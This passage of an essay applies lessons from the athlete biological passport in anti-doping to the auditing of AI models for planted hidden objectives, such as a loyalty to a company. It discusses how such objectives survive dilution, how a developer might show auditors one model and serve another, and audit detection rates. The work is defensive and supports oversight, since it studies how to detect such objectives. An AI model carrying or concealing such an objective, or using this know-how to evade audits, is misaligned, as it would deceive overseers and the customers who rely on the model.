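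The athlete then receives the file and can offer an explanation, such as an operation or a stay at altitude. The experts reconsider, and the anti-doping organisation brings a charge only if they are still unanimous. Otherwise, it continues testing and gathering information. Experts may also review a profile that the software did not flag, for example after a tip-off, but must then meet a stricter standard of proof.

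The experts base their opinion on how well each explanation fits the evidence:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the athlete doped) / P(evidence if the athlete did not)

An auditor can use the same ratio. Suppose 80% of models with a planted loyalty to Halvern and 70% of models trained innocently on its manuals would produce its name in the first readout. The ratio is 1.1, so the name is almost no evidence of a planted loyalty. If 70% of the first group but only 1% of the second would show the 40-point gap, the ratio for the gap is 70.

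Requiring all three experts to agree helps prevent false accusations, but it also misses some real cases. If each expert recognises 80% of real cases and their mistakes are independent, all three will agree on only 51%. Missing the other 49% is acceptable when the aim is to avoid a false accusation, but not when the decision is only whether to delay a release for more tests. An AI review panel could require unanimity to accuse someone but let any one concerned expert order a delay.

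### Cases without the substance

Under WADA's code, an organisation can prove doping without finding a drug. Iljukov, Bermon and Schumacher describe an example in *Application of the Athlete's Performance Passport for Doping Control* (2018). A national anti-doping organisation predicted runners' times from their earlier races with the formula

T = (D − W′) / CS

where D is the distance, CS is the speed a runner can sustain, and W′ is an allowance for short-term effort. For one runner, CS was 4.794 metres per second and W′ was 897 metres, which gave a predicted marathon time of 2 hours 23 minutes 35 seconds. He ran it in 2:17:31, which was 4.2% faster. Elite runners' results normally vary by 1.0% to 1.4%.

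Officials took blood four and eleven days after the race and found clear signs of blood doping, probably a transfusion. The runner admitted it and received a ban. The prediction probably made his time look more surprising than it was, because it relied on two races in which he had run slower than expected. He beat his best marathon time by only 2.4%. The error did little harm because officials used the prediction only to decide whom to test and when. An auditor can likewise use a weak alarm to decide what to test and when.

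The case of the tennis player Simona Halep shows that a charge can fail even when the expert panel supporting it is unanimous. Three experts who reviewed her biological passport were highly confident that its irregularities had no innocent explanation. In 2023, a tribunal banned her for four years because of those irregularities and a banned drug in her urine. Goldschmidt reports that the tribunal considered 51 blood samples and heard four experts on each side, some with opposite opinions. In 2024, the Court of Arbitration for Sport cut the ban to nine months (Liddell, Harman and Birch, 2025, in *Sport & Anti-Doping*) and dismissed the passport charge. A developer accused of planting an objective should likewise be able to have its own experts repeat the auditor's measurements.

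### What the passport has achieved

The International Testing Agency processed about 44,350 notifications from passport management units in 2024 (ITA, 2025). These notifications led to 6,414 follow-up actions, including 2,432 requests for targeted tests, about one for every 18 notifications.

Few passports lead to a sanction on their own. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* counts just over 180 violations worldwide between the passport's introduction and 2022. Norway's anti-doping organisation collected 5,516 blood passport samples from 830 athletes in ten years, but the blood passport alone led to no violations (Bækken, Holden and colleagues, 2022, *Ten years of collecting hematological athlete biological passport samples*).

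The passport may be more useful for choosing whom to test directly. *Trends in the Detection of Erythropoietin Receptor Agonists (ERAs) in Anti-Doping* (Equey, Broséus and colleagues, 2024) examined 390,197 testing sessions that included a test for EPO or similar drugs. Among endurance athletes, 0.62% of tests on those with a blood passport were positive, compared with 0.1% of tests on those without one. Some of this gap probably exists because officials collect passport samples from the athletes they consider most at risk of doping.

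### Does testing deter cheats?

Equey and colleagues also found that the share of positive tests fell from 0.31% for an athlete's first recorded test to 0.12% for the fifth and 0.06% for the tenth. The researchers, who work for WADA, interpret this as deterrence, but acknowledge that athletes may instead have switched to smaller doses, different timing or other drugs. Athletes who tested positive early may also be missing from the later figures.

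Cycling has similar evidence. Cyclingnews reports that about 10% of riders' samples had extreme levels of young red blood cells between 2001 and 2007, compared with 2% to 3% once the passport began. But riders who switched to smaller doses would also have fewer extreme values, so the drop doesn't show how many stopped doping.

Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, used a method that partly avoids this problem. They plotted the blood scores of everyone at a championship as a curve, and compared it with one simulated curve for clean athletes and another for athletes taking small doses of EPO:

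share doping = area between clean and observed curves / area between clean and doped curves

The estimate for endurance athletes was 18% in 2011, when athletics adopted the passport, and 15% in 2013, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two years may have been too short for the passport to change much. One country's estimate fell from 74% to 9% over that period, while another's rose from 0% to 27%.

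Positive tests are an even poorer guide to how many athletes dope. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* cites an anonymous survey at the 2011 championships in which an estimated 43.6% of athletes had used doping of any kind in the previous year, while only 0.5% of the official tests were positive.

Equey and colleagues regard a switch to smaller doses as a partial success, because a smaller dose helps the athlete less. Dilution may not weaken a model's hidden objective in the same way. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, the loyalty activated about as often after dilution. If alarms became rarer across the AI industry, it could mean that fewer people were planting hidden objectives or that they were hiding them better. To tell these apart, auditors would have to keep testing their methods on models with objectives deliberately planted in small doses.

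### Surprise visits and stored models

Anti-doping officials test without warning because drugs leave the body. But even unannounced tests can be predictable. Norway gave advance notice for only seven of its passport samples, yet officials collected about 85% of the samples between 6 and 9 in the morning or 6 and 11 at night, and only 12% at weekends. Bækken and colleagues suggest this was partly because many of the officials had daytime jobs.

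A hidden objective doesn't leave the weights in the same way, so a surprise visit is most useful for catching a developer that shows the auditor one model and gives customers another. The auditor could arrive on a random date, hash the weights in use and copy the current logs. If the developer serves customers the model it hid from the auditor for 30 days of the year, four random visits have a 29% chance of catching it, and twelve have a 64% chance. If the developer knows the dates, the chance is close to zero. The auditor should therefore choose the dates at random, without limiting them to days that suit the staff.

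Laboratories can also store samples and test them again years later with better methods, so an athlete who knows today's tests can't be sure of passing a future one. Goldschmidt notes that passport data help officials choose which samples to keep. Officials can also keep a new test secret so that athletes can't prepare for it. At the 2002 Salt Lake City Olympics, a laboratory secretly introduced a test for a new drug similar to EPO and caught three prominent cross-country skiers, according to Lewis, Mørkeberg and colleagues (2025), in *American College of Sports Medicine Expert Consensus Statement*.

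Stored models are easier to retest than urine samples, because copies don't deteriorate and a test doesn't use them up. A trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a large developer can easily afford to keep every released version. The auditor will also want the logs and the training data, which take more space. New tools could make retesting worthwhile within months. On some AuditBench models, a new steering tool roughly doubled the share of hidden behaviours that the auditing agent found.

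Theft is the main risk of storing weights outside the company. The developer could encrypt the copy and split the key with an independent body, so that neither could open it alone. If the auditor finds an objective in a retired model, the result would still matter, because later models may have learned from that model's output.

### What witnesses add

Many of the largest doping cases depended on investigations. Lewis and colleagues describe how Spanish police in Operation Puerto seized hundreds of bags of frozen blood and detailed transfusion calendars. Training calendars provided evidence in the BALCO case, and an investigation of the US Postal Service cycling team implicated more than a dozen riders. Other inquiries uncovered state-organised doping in Russia and a transfusion network in Germany and Austria. Calendars, blood bags and testimony are especially useful because no direct test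 yet exists for transfusions of an athlete's own blood.

Test results can also show investigators where to look. By January 2015, Russians accounted for 23 of the 37 passport cases in athletics worldwide, and one coach had trained 11 of the sanctioned athletes. Equey and colleagues add that sports bodies still impose few sanctions without supporting laboratory data.

Few tips lead to an investigation. In 2024, ITA received 1,042 tips, which led to 237 enquiries and 38 investigations. An AI auditor would also need people to sort through tips, but one good tip could save months of work. A colleague may know who asked for the Halvern conversations and why, which the auditor can't learn from the weights.

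### Protection for AI staff who report

Employees take a risk when they talk to outsiders, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. On 9 October 2026, the company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) gives both sides.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details of what the three had done.

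The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

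These accounts don't settle who is right. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint about confidential information, and the dismissals may still have made other employees more afraid to speak to evaluators. An audit contract can reduce this problem by listing what staff may tell the auditor and requiring an independent review before the company disciplines anyone for speaking to the auditor.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act, but only if their work includes assessing or managing critical safety risks. An engineer who prepares data and notices 460 strange conversations might not be covered. The act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with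 the power to investigate, but it doesn't list outside auditors. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reasonably believes they are reporting a breach of the law, but secretly favouring one storage company may not be illegal. The European Union's whistleblower directive also protects contractors and former staff, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the act.

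### Choosing the consequences

The more an action would harm someone innocent, the stronger the evidence for it should be.

| Consequence | Evidence to require | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | An alarm that the follow-up has not yet explained | A few weeks' sales |
| Retraining from an earlier checkpoint | An unwanted behaviour and the data that probably caused it | Computing power and time |
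| Disclosure to users and regulators | A confirmed behaviour that could affect them | Damage to the company's reputation |
| Penalties | Proof of who was responsible and what they intended | Punishment of an innocent person or company |

Sports regulators also act before reaching a verdict. Inrng's *Oier Lazkano Suspended* reports that cycling's governing body provisionally suspended the rider over unexplained abnormalities in his biological passport, and stresses that he is still innocent at that stage. Delaying a model's release is milder because it stops a product rather than a person's career. If customers already use the model, the developer may have to withdraw it or return to an earlier version while the auditor investigates.

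Retraining works only if it starts from a checkpoint saved before the concealed training and the developer removes the data responsible. The retrained model also needs a new audit. Training the existing model a little more until the behaviour disappears costs less, but may suppress the behaviour only in the situations the developer tests. After a doping violation based on an athlete's biological passport, sports authorities restart the passport so that the doped values no longer affect the athlete's personal range. An auditor should likewise remove the suspect checkpoints from the baseline but keep them as evidence.

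Disclosure lets customers check decisions they made with the model's help. In the Halvern case, public authorities might want to review recent contracts. The developer can tell them about the preference without naming the employee, whose intention nobody has yet established.

Penalties also require a standard of proof. Sports tribunals use "comfortable satisfaction", which Goldschmidt places between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. A penalty deters people only if they expect to be caught and the punishment outweighs the gain. California's act allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. If an audit had a 22% chance of catching a hidden objective, which is the average for the hardest AuditBench models, the expected fine for one violation would be at most $220,000. A leading AI company would probably be deterred more by losing a release or its customers' trust.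 If the company's leaders are the suspects, someone outside the company also needs the power to stop the release, because otherwise the leaders would decide.
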